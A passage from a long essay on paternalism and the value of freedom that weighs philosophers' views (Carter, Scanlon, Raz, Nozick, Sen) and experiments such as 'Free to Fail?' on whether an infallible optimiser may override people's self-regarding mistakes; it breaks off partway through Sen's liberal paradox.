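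Counting also ignores how secure the options are. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, describes the view that a person isn't free if somebody else could easily stop her with impunity, even if nobody does, because she then acts only with that person's permission. On this view, a bank that can block any payment reduces the woman's freedom to make sound investments as well as bad ones. How much it reduces her freedom to make sound ones depends on what would have to change before the bank started blocking them.

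### Whether freedom has value whatever the options are

The philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that having options is worth something beyond the value of the particular things one can do. The freedom to visit a friend has specific value because visiting her is worth doing. Carter also thinks that freedom can be measured, and that people who have more of it have something more valuable.

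As Sher points out, non-specific value isn't the same as intrinsic value. Money has non-specific value because it is worth having before one knows what to buy, but it is only a means. Hayek valued freedom in roughly this way, as a means to discoveries that nobody can foresee. Freedom's non-specific value would constrain an infallible optimiser only if freedom were more than a means to something else.

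Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, sets out and then rejects an argument that liberty is important because it is valuable in itself. Vasilij and Rose are both happy communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with the Party about everything and could not be anything but a communist. Rose lives in New York and devotes her free time to the cause, though she could be many other things. Suppose that being a communist is the only valuable option either of them has, and that Rose's other options are neither good nor bad. Many people still think Rose has the better life. Since both achieve the same valuable thing and differ only in how free they are, it seems that freedom itself must make her life better.

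Pellegrino replies by comparing three lives. Ludwig's family started him on the piano before he could understand what it was, and he has had a rich life as a musician without ever choosing it. Franz was born to poor peasants, chose music late and became an acclaimed violinist. Wolfgang drifted freely from one bizarre venture to another and now lives on welfare. According to Pellegrino, someone who believes in the non-specific value of freedom must rank Wolfgang's life equal to Franz's and above Ludwig's, which seems absurd.

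He also argues that such a person must prefer two worthless options to a single valuable one, so freedom overrides every other value. His strongest objection is that, on this view, any set of valuable options, however good, is worse than some larger set of worthless ones. He calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion".

The first two objections are unfair to Carter's idea. Someone can hold that freedom has some value of its own without holding that it is the only thing that counts. Suppose a valuable option is worth 10 and every option, even a worthless one, adds 1 for the freedom it provides. One valuable option then scores 11 and two worthless ones score 2, so Wolfgang can be freer than Ludwig and still have a much worse life.

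This reply does not answer the third objection, because twelve worthless options would score 12. The obvious fix is to make each extra option add less than the one before. The table compares a constant value of 1 per option with a value that starts at 1 and halves with each extra option.

| Set of options | Each option adds 1 | Each option adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 valuable option | 11 | 11 |
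| 2 worthless options | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 worthless options | 12 | about 2 |
| 1,000 worthless options | 1,000 | about 2 |

With halving, no number of worthless options can be worth more than 2 in total, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. But halving also makes freedom's own value nearly useless for defending any particular option, because a twenty-first option adds only about a millionth. A defender of non-specific value could choose a slower decline, but as long as the total has a ceiling, each further option must eventually add almost nothing. On this view, an optimiser should not leave the woman with just one option, but it can take away the restaurant with almost no loss of freedom's own value, because she has thousands of other things she could do with her money.

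Pellegrino thinks the argument about Vasilij and Rose wrongly assumes that whatever makes a life better must add value of its own. He compares freedom with the pleasure taken by Dick, who can always tell what is right and delights in doing the opposite. Pleasure is usually good, but Dick's makes his conduct worse, so what a thing contributes can depend on its surroundings. Pellegrino thinks some activities need freedom to be valuable. Rose's activism is worth more than Vasilij's because she could have done otherwise, although having other options isn't itself a good. If he is right, people need real alternatives to what they do, but it is less clear that any of these has to be a mistake, since Rose's alternatives were all harmless.

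Cote, who defends the non-specific value of freedom, answers Sen differently. He thinks the quality of a person's options affects how valuable her freedom is, but not how much of it she has. The condemned man and the student could then be equally free, even though the student's freedom is worth far more. This lets us admit that removing a bad option reduces someone's freedom while denying that she has lost much.

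### Options that nobody should take

Sher has a better test of whether unused options matter. Ann would never criticise the government, because she thinks she owes it loyalty whatever it does, so the right to criticise it has no option value for her. Yet most people would think it wrong for the government to take away her ability to criticise it. Sher takes this as a reason to give some options "access value", meaning that being able to take them is worth something whether or not anyone ever does.

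One proposal combines access value with option value by giving each a weight and adding them up. The resulting optimiser might keep open an option that nobody wants, even if everyone would be better off without it. It would also trade access against welfare, like an optimiser that treats freedom as part of welfare.

Ann's case doesn't show that bad options have access value, because criticising a government is often the right thing to do. She refuses an option that is good for others to have and might one day be good for her to use. Rose's case doesn't show it either, since nothing she could do instead was bad. A proper test would be an option that nobody should ever take, such as drinking antifreeze. It is hard to believe that having this option makes anyone's life better.

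The restaurant case falls somewhere in between. People reasonably want to be able to back a friend with their savings, even though doing so is a mistake in this case. If access value belongs to attributes, as in Sher's model, the bank takes away something of value only if the woman has no other way to back a friend. A system that blocked her worst investments but let her make a smaller loan to the same friend might preserve nearly all of that value.

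A bad option can also be useful to someone who turns it down. Cote argues that freedom has "diagnostic value" because having opportunities teaches people about themselves and makes them better at judging and choosing. A cashier who has been alone with the till every night for a year and taken nothing knows more about her own honesty than one who has never been alone with it. This is a reason to leave some temptations in place, although an optimiser could get most of the benefit from small ones, for example by letting the cashier count the till each evening but keeping her away from the safe.

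None of this explains why people object so strongly when someone removes an option that they would be foolish to take. If a government kept everyone from getting a drug that ruins all who use it, people would have the same options as if the drug had never been invented. Some people would complain about the government, but nobody complains when such a drug has never been invented. The missing option has the same value in both cases, so its value can't explain the difference. Their complaint must be about the government deciding for them.

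## Freedom as part of welfare, and what people will pay for it

A utilitarian can accept this complaint and still hold that only welfare matters, if running one's own life is part of living well. She then denies only the fourth premise of the argument for removing the freedom to err, that losing a choice is not itself a loss of welfare.

Hedonists can't say this, because they can count only the feeling of being in charge, and the woman with the restaurant would feel just as much in charge after the bank's fake error message as after a real one. A desire theorist can count her loss if she wants to decide for herself what happens to her money, because the bank frustrates that desire whether or not she knows. Someone who thinks welfare consists of a list of goods can add self-direction to the list, but has to explain why it belongs there.

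### Choosing as exercise and as achievement

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that choosing one's own plan of life takes observation, reasoning, judgment, decision, and the self-control to stick to the decision. He says that someone who lets other people choose it for him needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill thought these faculties improve with use, as muscles do, so making choices helps people choose better later.

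He then considers a man whom other people guide along a good path and keep out of harm's way, without his using any of these faculties, and asks what would be "his comparative worth as a human being". An infallible optimiser could give everyone a life close to this, and Mill clearly thinks the man is missing something. But "worth" suggests that the man is less admirable, which doesn't mean he is worse off. Mill needs him to be worse off for freedom to count towards welfare, and he asserts this more than he argues for it.

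Mill also imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought replacing the people of his day with them would be a considerable loss. He was right, but a hedonist would agree, since automatons presumably enjoy nothing. The man kept out of harm's way is a better test of whether freedom matters apart from pleasure, because he may be perfectly comfortable.

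In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka values choice because he thinks it is good for people to shape the world according to their intentions, whether or not choosing trains their faculties. Suppose two women become vets, one who chose the job from ten careers and one who could do nothing else. Both have made it true that they are vets, but the first has also made it true that she is not a baker, a pilot or any of the other things she turned down. Circumstances settled those facts for the second woman. By Hurka's measure, the first woman has achieved more, even if both do the same work equally well.

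Unlike option value, this gives some weight to options that nobody should take. The widower who turns down a swindler's offer for his house has settled one more fact about his life than he would have if the swindler had never called, but it is hard to believe that this makes his life much better. And as with Carter's non-specific value, losing one option out of thousands would make little difference.

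Hurka's argument applies less well to people who take the bad option. The woman intends to help start a thriving restaurant, but the one she helps start goes bankrupt. She has shaped the world, but not in the way she intended. So the argument supports leaving bad options available more clearly than it supports letting people take them.

### Why people want outcomes to depend on them

Hurka's argument also treats all free choices much alike, but most people would rather lose their choice of broadband supplier than their choice of spouse. In *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Oxford lectures, the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice. These reasons apply to some choices much more than others.

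One reason to value choice is that a person's choice predicts what will satisfy her. Scanlon orders from a menu because he is likely to pick something he will enjoy. The value of choosing for this reason depends on how well he chooses and on who else could choose for him. When he is drunk, keen to show off his French, or eating unfamiliar food with friends who know it, he may eat better if someone else orders. A good enough optimiser would always order better for him than he would himself.

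Scanlon's other two reasons still apply when someone else would choose better. A choice can have "demonstrative" value because it shows something about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to like one she picked. A present he chose shows that he remembered the day, thought about her and took some trouble. For similar reasons he wants to furnish his own flat and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. He feels this more strongly about his career and how he lives.

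A choice can also have "symbolic" value when people normally make it for themselves and losing it would mark someone as incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even though someone else would choose a better meal for him, to avoid publicly admitting that he doesn't know what the dishes are.

The woman's investment has almost no predictive value, since she hasn't looked at the accounts. Its demonstrative value could be large, because putting her savings into the restaurant shows her friend how much she believes in him. A failed transfer would preserve some of this value, since he would know she had tried to send the money. If the bank hid the fact that it had overruled her, she would also avoid public embarrassment. If it told her openly, she would lose more symbolic value but would at least know what had happened.

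Scanlon thinks that paternalistic laws are likely to seem justified when four conditions hold:

- People who make the choice risk a very serious loss.
- Their choosing is a poor way of avoiding that loss.
- They lose little demonstrative value if the law makes the choice for them.
- The tendency to choose badly is widespread, so the law doesn't single out one group as inferior.

A law against selling antifreeze in sports-drink bottles meets all four conditions, but a ban on lending to friends fails the third. Scanlon thinks the bitterness about paternalism comes mostly from cases where people disagree about whether a choice is foolish. Someone who values a risky pastime resents a law that treats her as incompetent when she just wants different things from the majority.

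People also disagree about how much a particular choice is worth. Some drivers regard a fine for not wearing a seat belt, or even a warning buzzer, as a serious loss of freedom. Scanlon considers the loss trivial and would rather have the buzzer. An optimiser that knew everyone well could use what he calls "fully individualized" values, which reflect how much each choice really matters for a person, given her aims and her skill at choosing. In public argument, people have to use rough standard values instead. For example, we take for granted that choosing our own clothes matters a great deal and choosing other people's matters much less, although a few people would disagree.

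Scanlon is not a utilitarian, and he says the demand to let outcomes depend on people's choices is separate from the demand to promote their welfare. He judges institutions by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, and people may reasonably insist on shaping their own lives under decent conditions. A utilitarian who borrows his three reasons has to turn them into quantities of welfare, which Scanlon did not intend.

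He also admits that his account works less well where nobody wants the bad option. In his example, officials dig up hazardous waste and warn residents to stay indoors. Nobody values the opportunity to breathe in the chemicals, and everyone would prefer the danger to be gone. The freedom to make an error like that has no demonstrative value to include in the welfare calculation.

### Whether a bad choice shares in the value

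In *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. If a misanthrope thinks other people's love is worthless, being loved does little for his life. Someone whom the law forces to pray gains nothing from the prayers if she sees no point in them. Dworkin's argument implies that an optimiser gains less by removing a choice, whereas Hurka's implies that removing it does more harm.

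Suppose a father could force his daughter to study medicine instead of painting. A life in medicine would be worth 100 to her if she came to endorse it and nothing if she didn't, while a life as a painter, which she already endorses, would be worth 60. Forcing her makes her life better on average only if there is more than a 60% chance that she will come to endorse medicine. Dworkin accepted that people sometimes do come to endorse what they were forced to do. A child made to practise music may later be glad of it, and has lost little if she isn't. But the endorsement has to be genuine, so the father could not produce it by hypnotising or frightening his daughter.

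The condition seems too strict. If a doctor has saved hundreds of lives but still thinks she should have been a painter, medicine has surely added something to her life. If her career were worth 50 without her endorsement, forcing her into it would need only a 20% chance of success.

Dworkin's argument doesn't help the woman with the restaurant much either. He allowed laws that make people wear seat belts, because almost everyone already wants to avoid injury and the law only helps them do it. If the bank saved her money and she later spent it on a flat she loved, she would endorse the flat. A requirement of endorsement protects people's choice of ends better than their freedom to make mistakes about means, and most self-regarding errors are about means.

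Joseph Raz valued autonomy as highly as any of these philosophers, but only in pursuit of the good. Robert George drew on this claim when he objected to a right to do wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz went further and argued that choosing something bad autonomously makes a life worse than drifting into it would. He imagined a man who lives at the bottom of a pit, with enough to eat, and can choose only trivial things such as when to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts day and night, so that every choice she makes is about survival. Neither is autonomous. Both need a range of worthwhile options, and adding worthless or evil ones would not help them.

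If Raz is right, an optimiser destroys nothing of value when it removes only errors and wrongs. Yet he opposed most coercion of people who harm nobody else, partly because he saw no practical way to coerce someone out of a bad option without interfering with her other choices. Prison, for example, takes away nearly every option a prisoner has. A bank that can stop a single payment avoids this problem. But Raz also thought that coercion normally expresses disrespect for the person coerced, and stopping the payment could still do that.

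Wrongs to others provide some support for Raz. If self-direction has value whatever people choose, a utilitarian who stops a burglar must count the burglar's lost autonomy as a harm. That harm would be too small to justify allowing the burglary, but many people would say it shouldn't count at all. Errors that affect only the person who makes them are different. A man who spends ten years writing a novel that isn't worth reading has made a mistake, but it still seems to matter that he chose to write it.

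### The price of an error

If freedom is part of welfare, it can be weighed against other gains in welfare. In the pension example, removing the choice gained 9, so employees should keep the choice only if choosing is worth more than 9 to each of them.

How much choosing must be worth to justify leaving people free depends on how precisely the optimiser can intervene. Suppose it is now infallible, and 20 of the 100 employees would choose the plan that is 60 worse for them. If it chooses for everyone, those 20 gain 60 each, but all 100 lose the value of choosing, so leaving everyone free is better if choosing is worth more than 12 to each employee. If it overrules only the 20, only they lose the value of choosing, and each gains 60, so leaving them free is better only if choosing is worth more than 60 to each of them.

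Freedom is therefore five times harder to defend against an optimiser that can pick out individual errors than against one that has to make a rule for everybody. A defender of freedom could reply that the other 80 people also lose something, because they now choose only with the optimiser's permission. That would lower the figure, but to bring it back to 12, each of the 80 would have to lose as much as each person the optimiser overruled.

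The result also depends on how the value of choosing changes with the stakes. If every choice had a fixed value of 10, an optimiser would let people choose their own lunch but would choose their careers for them, which is nearly the opposite of what Mill and Scanlon wanted. If choosing were instead worth a share of the difference between the options, the size of that difference wouldn't matter. The original pension optimiser cut the error rate by 15 percentage points, so leaving people free would be better if the share were above 15%, whether the plans differed by 60 or by 6,000. But when an optimiser is certain that a particular person is about to err, intervening prevents the whole loss, so only a share above 100% would protect her choice.

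Counting freedom as part of welfare is therefore a better argument against general bans than against stopping an error that is serious and certain.

### What people do about a stranger's mistake

Economists have tried to measure how much people value freedom. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, asked more than 14,000 Americans whether they would prevent a stranger's mistake. The stranger chose between $4 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The experimenters had checked that strangers preferred the $4 when the odds were clear, but chose the gamble when the presentation misled them about the odds. The participants, called spectators, knew this. Their knowledge removes the usual excuse for leaving people alone, which is that they may know something about their own interests that others don't.

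In the first study, 8,004 spectators each made one decision about one stranger, and the experimenters carried out one decision in five. Half of the spectators could make a hard intervention, which gave the stranger the $4 and no choice. The other half could make a soft one, which told the stranger the true odds and would also lead to the stranger getting the $4. Without an intervention, the stranger would get the gamble. When the stranger had miscalculated the odds, about 86% of the spectators who could correct them did so, but only 33.5% of those who could take the choice away did. When the stranger had received wrong information, the figures were 87.5% and 30.0%.

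It therefore mattered little whose fault the mistake was. Republicans and other spectators made very similar decisions. Bartling and colleagues suggest that political disputes about paternalism may be more about whether policies work than how much people value freedom.

These results don't show why so few people would take the choice away. A spectator might refuse because she respects the stranger's freedom, or because she thinks the gamble is the better option, since it pays $5 on average. To separate these reasons, a second study with 6,033 new spectators added a group who had to assign the stranger one of the two options.

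| What spectators could do | What they did |
|---|---|
| Give the $4, or let the mistaken choice stand | 35.4% gave the $4 |
| Correct the odds, or let the mistaken choice stand | 82.5% corrected the odds |
| Give the $4, or give the gamble | 69.8% gave the $4 |

The last row shows the share of spectators who thought the $4 was better for the stranger. If spectators had cared only about welfare, the same share would have given the $4 in the first row. The two shares differ by 34.4 percentage points. Bartling and colleagues call these spectators libertarian paternalists, people who will help someone towards what that person prefers, but only in ways that leave the choice open.

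They class another 52.9% as welfarists, who look only at the outcome. These are the 35.4% who took the choice away and the 17.5% who would not even correct the odds, presumably because they thought the gamble was better for the stranger. The remaining 12.7% fit neither type. They would have assigned the gamble themselves but would still tell the stranger the truth and let the stranger choose the $4. Together with the libertarian paternalists, they make up the 47.1% who put some weight on freedom.

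Each spectator faced only one of the three decisions, so these estimates describe the population and can't identify any individual's type. They also depend on assumptions about why people hold back. Someone who thinks strangers' bets are none of her business, or who clicks through the questions carelessly, might not correct the odds, and the method would count her as a welfarist. The estimate of 34.4% has a similar weakness. Spectators in the first row could avoid responsibility by doing nothing, whereas those in the last row had to make a choice, so some of the difference may reflect a reluctance to act rather than respect for freedom.

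Bartling and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025, and the abstract still reports about half welfarists and a third libertarian paternalists. In 2026 the University of Zurich's page on Björn Bartling listed the revision as "revise and resubmit" at the *Economic Journal*, meaning the editors had asked for changes but not yet accepted it.

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries for *Paternalism Across the World* and found that people generally prefer soft paternalism to hard, as Americans do, though views vary strikingly both between and within countries. The study concerns government policies, so someone who opposes a ban may simply distrust the government. The American experiments avoided this ambiguity. Bartling's registered design (2022) also planned to measure how far people trust individuals and governments to make good decisions.

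It also matters whose freedom is at stake. *Free to Fail?* asked people about strangers, but *Free to choose or free to lose*, a study of Denmark and nine Western democracies, finds that people targeted by paternalism oppose it more than others do. Scanlon's account would predict this, because the people who make a supposedly bad choice are the most likely to see value in it. A paternalist would expect it too, since people who choose an option would probably mind losing it.

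### How paternalists decide what is good for others

The spectators in *Free to Fail?* knew what the stranger would want. Real planners often have to guess, and *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied how people make such guesses. Participants decided which of three options to make available to someone else. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and the options that paid more that day paid less in total. For example, the options might be nothing that day and 15 later, 2 that day and 9 later, or 4 that day and 2 later.

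When the first option was on the list, 15% of participants withheld the second and 31% withheld the third. They could instead have written the recipient a message or marked an option with a warning. Recipients ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked one that was, so withholding an option did not spare them the struggle of resisting temptation. Most of the participants who withheld options believed they were helping.

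Ambuehl and colleagues found that participants who chose patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others than impatient participants did. They call this "ideals-projective" paternalism, because people seem to apply their own ideals to someone else's life. Similarly, light drinkers were more willing than heavy drinkers to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction. The finding about patience is evidence against another explanation, that people restrict others in the ways they would like to be restricted themselves, as when a smoker who wishes he could stop might want cigarettes kept from everyone. If this were common, the impatient participants would have imposed more patience.

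When the experimenters delayed all the payments, so that no option offered money on the day, participants imposed slightly more patience. This means they were not mainly worried about the pull of immediate money. They took some account of what the other person wanted, and were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were content to be impatient.

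Participants also overestimated how many people would choose as they did. Patient participants imposed stricter limits than impatient ones, but because they expected other people to be patient too, both groups thought their limits would affect about the same number of people. The patient participants underestimated this number, and Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were misguided even by the participants' own standards. A planner who makes the same error will think people are giving up very little freedom, because he assumes few of them would have used it.

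### What people give up to keep control

Other experiments measure what people will pay to make decisions that affect themselves. This is difficult because someone might keep control just because she expects to do better that way. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way around this problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let an agent make both decisions. More effort gave a better chance of success. The principal stated the least effort from the agent that would make her willing to delegate, so at exactly that level she was indifferent between delegating and keeping control.

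Keeping the decision and handing it to the agent each amount to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the experiment, the principals valued both gambles with nobody in control. If they had cared only about money, the two gambles should have been worth the same to them whenever they were indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. But they valued the gamble from handing over about 17% more on average, so they must have been giving up that much to keep the decision. A principal whose gamble from keeping control was worth £10 to her would not hand over until the agent's gamble was worth about £11.70.

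In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. The experimenters also asked how likely participants thought each outcome was, because people who overrate themselves would bet on themselves too often even if they cared nothing for control. Given these beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their expected winnings. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

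What they were paying for is less clear. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a follow-up in France and Japan, finds that neither power over another person nor independence from another person explains the value people place on decision rights. The remaining explanation is something closer to self-reliance, a wish for results to come from one's own decisions. If so, people might pay to keep a decision from a benevolent optimiser as readily as from a bossy colleague.

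The control premium could be large enough to change whether the optimiser should choose for everyone in the pension example, where employees who choose for themselves get an average of 88. Eight per cent of that is about 7, less than the 9 they would gain if the original optimiser chose for them. Fifteen per cent is about 13, more than they would gain even if an infallible optimiser chose for everyone. Both are far below the 60 needed to justify leaving a person free to choose when the optimiser knows they are making a mistake.

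### What small stakes can show

These figures come from bets of a few dollars, and applying them to pensions would be rash. Someone may give up fifty cents to back her own answer in a quiz but refuse to give up 15% of her retirement income to pick her own fund. Yet she might accept a loss that large to choose her own career or spouse, since those choices show far more about her than a quiz answer does. If Scanlon is right, there is no single control premium to measure, because the value of choosing depends on what the choice shows about the person who makes it.

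The experiments show that people can still care about control when they have little practical reason to. In *Free to Fail?* the spectators could not have believed that the stranger knew best, and in the quiz the experimenters accounted for overconfidence. This is evidence against the idea that people value freedom only because they expect to choose better than others would.

People's willingness to pay for control is weaker evidence that freedom is part of welfare. Paying shows that a person wants control, and for a desire theorist that may be enough to make it part of her welfare. Others can say that paying 15% to stay in charge of a trivial bet is another mistake. The argument for an optimiser starts from the claim that people often want what is bad for them, so its supporters will not accept people's spending as proof of what is good for them.

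Participants also knew who was making each decision, so none of them was in the position of the woman with the restaurant, who believes that she is in charge when the bank is. The participants might have been paying for the feeling of control, which a hedonist can count as part of welfare and which a skilful optimiser can give people without giving them control. To test this, an experimenter could ask people in advance whether they would accept a better outcome from someone who secretly overruled them and let them think they had chosen it themselves. Those who refused would care about more than the feeling of control.

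*Free to Fail?* also cannot show whether people place a high but limited value on freedom or would refuse to trade it for any sum. In the theory that Bartling and colleagues use, a libertarian paternalist never removes a choice, however much welfare is at stake. But the spectators saw only one set of stakes. The stranger preferred $4 to the gamble, so the mistake could not cost more than $4 and probably cost much less, since the gamble might still pay $10. A spectator who thought a stranger's freedom was worth $5 would have acted the same way as one who thought no sum could justify taking it away. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to raise the cost of the mistake, to $400 or the stranger's life savings, and see how many of the 34.4% changed their minds.

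## Freedom as a limit on the optimiser

Someone who would not take away a stranger's choice for any sum treats freedom as a limit on what people may do to one another. They think the bank has no right to block the transfer, however much the woman with the restaurant stands to lose.

Robert Nozick gave the best-known statement of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that there are things no person or group may do to an individual, even to improve society, and he called these limits side constraints. They mostly forbid interference, so one can respect them by leaving people alone.

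### A constraint is not a goal

Suppose a hacker breaks into a bank's systems and threatens to delay ten customers' payments for a week unless the bank delays one payment by another customer, whom he dislikes. Nobody would lose anything except the freedom to decide when to pay. A bank whose goal was to minimise interference would do as he asked, since one delayed payment is better than ten. A bank that treated freedom as a side constraint would refuse, though it could still warn the ten customers or try to lock the hacker out.

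Nozick considered and rejected the goal of minimising rights violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the only way to stop a murderer from killing three people is to kill a fourth, innocent person. Nozick's view forbids that killing. A bystander who refuses to kill does not violate the constraint against killing, even though the murderer then violates it three times.

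Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people live separate lives. Someone may sensibly put up with a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, and utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, so that one person may have to suffer harm to spare others greater harm. Nozick objected that the person who has the operation gets the benefit, but society isn't a person, so one person's gain can't compensate it for another's loss. Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams (1982) make a similar complaint in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, where they say utilitarians take no more notice of individual people than someone studying national petrol consumption takes of individual petrol tanks.

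The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian doesn't have to think of society as one big person. He can say that it is always rational to reduce the total burden, and that the painful operation is just a case where one person bears all of it. Nozick also needs a further step to show that imposing a sacrifice wrongs the person who bears it. Even if a gain to one person never makes up for a loss to another, it only follows that nobody has to make sacrifices for others.

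### Why the argument does not yet cover paternalism

A bigger problem is that Nozick's argument doesn't cover the woman with the restaurant. He argues that we may not sacrifice one person to benefit another, but the bank would be blocking her transfer for her own good. The harms and benefits would all be hers, and even Nozick allows us to weigh them against each other within one life.

Nozick saw this problem. He strongly opposed paternalism, but he admitted that a ban on sacrificing people for others would not produce "a prohibition on paternalist aggression". The difficulty gets worse in a later chapter, where he suggests that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without her consent if they fully compensate her. Lawyers call this kind of protection a liability rule, under which others may override a right if they pay for the damage. Under a property rule, they need the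 owner's consent, whatever they offer her. If only a liability rule protected the woman's right to her savings, the bank could block the transfer and owe her nothing, because blocking it would leave her better off.

She therefore needs a right to make the decision, even one that lowers her own welfare. Nozick describes property rights this way, as the right to choose what happens to a thing, but he doesn't explain how the separateness of persons leads to that stronger right.

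He comes closer when he discusses the meaning of life. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, and that side constraints protect their capacity to do so. This argument would apply to paternalism, because an optimiser that steers someone into a better life has replaced her plan with its own. But a woman stopped from making one investment by a fake error message can still plan, and keeping her savings may help her carry out her other plans. The argument works best against an optimiser that overrules people so often that they no longer run their own lives.

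Nozick asked why we shouldn't then maximise the total amount of meaning in people's lives. The philosopher Ralf Bader replies on his behalf that others must respect people's choices because people can have meaningful lives, not because rights help bring such lives about. On this reading, the bank would wrong the woman even if its interference made her life more meaningful.

### Why refuse one interference to prevent ten?

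The bank's answer to the hacker looks strange to a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, because if holding up one payment is bad, holding up ten is worse. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that a consequentialist thinks we should minimise even the intentional killing of innocent people, if necessary by killing one ourselves. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

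Nozick's defenders can reply that the puzzle rests on assumptions they deny, namely that holding up a payment is wrong because of its bad results and that those results add up across people. Lecture notes from Pomona College make the same point about a sheriff who refuses to kill one innocent person to save several. His refusal would be irrational if his goal were to minimise innocent deaths, but it makes sense if he is obeying a rule about what he may do. This reply shows that the constraint is consistent, but doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it.

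One positive answer is that duties are personal. The bank and the hacker each have a duty not to hold up customers' payments, but the bank has no duty to make the hacker perform his. Critics find this self-absorbed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), it seems to let people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world gets much worse. The answer also needs adjusting when one agent is responsible for all the interferences. Suppose the bank knows that a fault in its own software will hold up ten payments next month unless it holds up one today. A defender must then say that the duty applies to each act separately, so the bank may not break it today to avoid breaking it ten times later.

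Another answer is based on the status of the person who suffers the interference. Frances Kamm argues that people are inviolable, which means that others may not easily use them for the greater good. If the bank could hold up one customer's payment whenever this would protect ten others, all eleven would have a lower status. But Cote notes that Kamm also values people's "saveability", their importance as people worth saving from harm. A rule that forbids rescuing the ten reduces their saveability.

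A more radical answer is that wrongs to different people don't add up, because no one suffers the total. This would remove the puzzle, but if wrongs don't add up across people, harms don't either. Someone who could turn a runaway trolley away from one worker and towards five others would then have no reason not to, and few deontologists would accept that.

These answers protect the eleventh customer better than they protect the woman. Suppose the bank foresees that if she loses her savings, she will have to move in with a domineering brother who will overrule ten of her later decisions. Blocking this one choice would save ten others of her own, so the bank would not be sacrificing her for anyone else. A defender of the limit has to say that the woman has the authority to decide how much of her future freedom to risk, just as she does with her money. That is plausible for a competent adult,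 but it goes well beyond a ban on using people.

### Limits that eventually give way

Nozick left open whether one may violate a side constraint to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Many deontologists allow this and say that a constraint holds only up to a threshold. A 2011 chapter, *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If people's separateness matters to some extent, that supports a constraint with some force, but it does not by itself show that the constraint can never be overridden.

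Absolute limits also have a problem with risk. Even the best criminal court will occasionally convict an innocent person, which violates that person's rights. If we must never risk violating a right when we could avoid it, we should close the courts, since we violate no one's rights by leaving burglars alone. Nozick didn't want this, and he allowed punishment after a fair and reliable trial. Cote argues that anyone who makes this exception has given up the absolute limit, because the exception is justified by how badly things would go without punishment. Burglars don't agree to stand trial, so courts can't avoid the problem the way a bank can, by having customers agree to fraud checks when they open an account.

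Cote's alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected value of *W* − *γD*. *W* is the value of the outcome, *D* measures how badly the option disrespects people's rights, and *γ* sets how much rights count against everything else. *D* gives much more weight to violations the agent commits than to ones she fails to prevent.

For the woman alone, a penalty of 60 for blocking the transfer works just as it would if choosing were worth 60 to her as part of her welfare. The difference appears when someone else threatens people's freedom. Suppose each payment that the bank holds up carries a penalty of 60, and each one that it merely fails to protect carries a penalty of 2:

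| Payments the hacker threatens | Penalty for refusing him | Penalty for holding up one payment | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | Refuse |
| 29 | 58 | 60 | Refuse |
| 31 | 62 | 60 | Hold up the payment |

An optimiser that counted freedom only as part of welfare would weigh all these payments equally and give in once the hacker threatened two.

Larry Alexander, who defends absolute limits, thinks thresholds lead to silly results. Suppose the hacker threatens 31 payments, the bank starts to comply, and he then drops his threat against two of them. The bank must apparently stop. Cote thinks this is what happens when people learn something new. A man walking across town to meet a date turns back if she cancels, but that doesn't make his original plan foolish. Cote admits that any exact threshold will be partly a matter of convention, but egalitarians face the same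 difficulty when they decide how much extra weight to give the worst off.

It is harder to say whether the woman's losses to herself could ever reach the threshold. Nozick's exception seems meant for disasters, and one person losing her savings is not a disaster. If the penalty were only 60, however, the limit would protect people's freedom to make small mistakes but not serious ones, where they most resent interference and an optimiser can help most.

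### Sen's liberal paradox

A limit on the optimiser can reduce welfare even when nobody makes a mistake. Sen proved in 1970 that protecting even a tiny area of choice can conflict with what everyone wants. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

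| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First | No one reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Third | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Suppose we want to rank the three outcomes for society, and we give each person the final say over his or her own reading:

1. "No one reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in whether Prude reads. He prefers not to, so "no one reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
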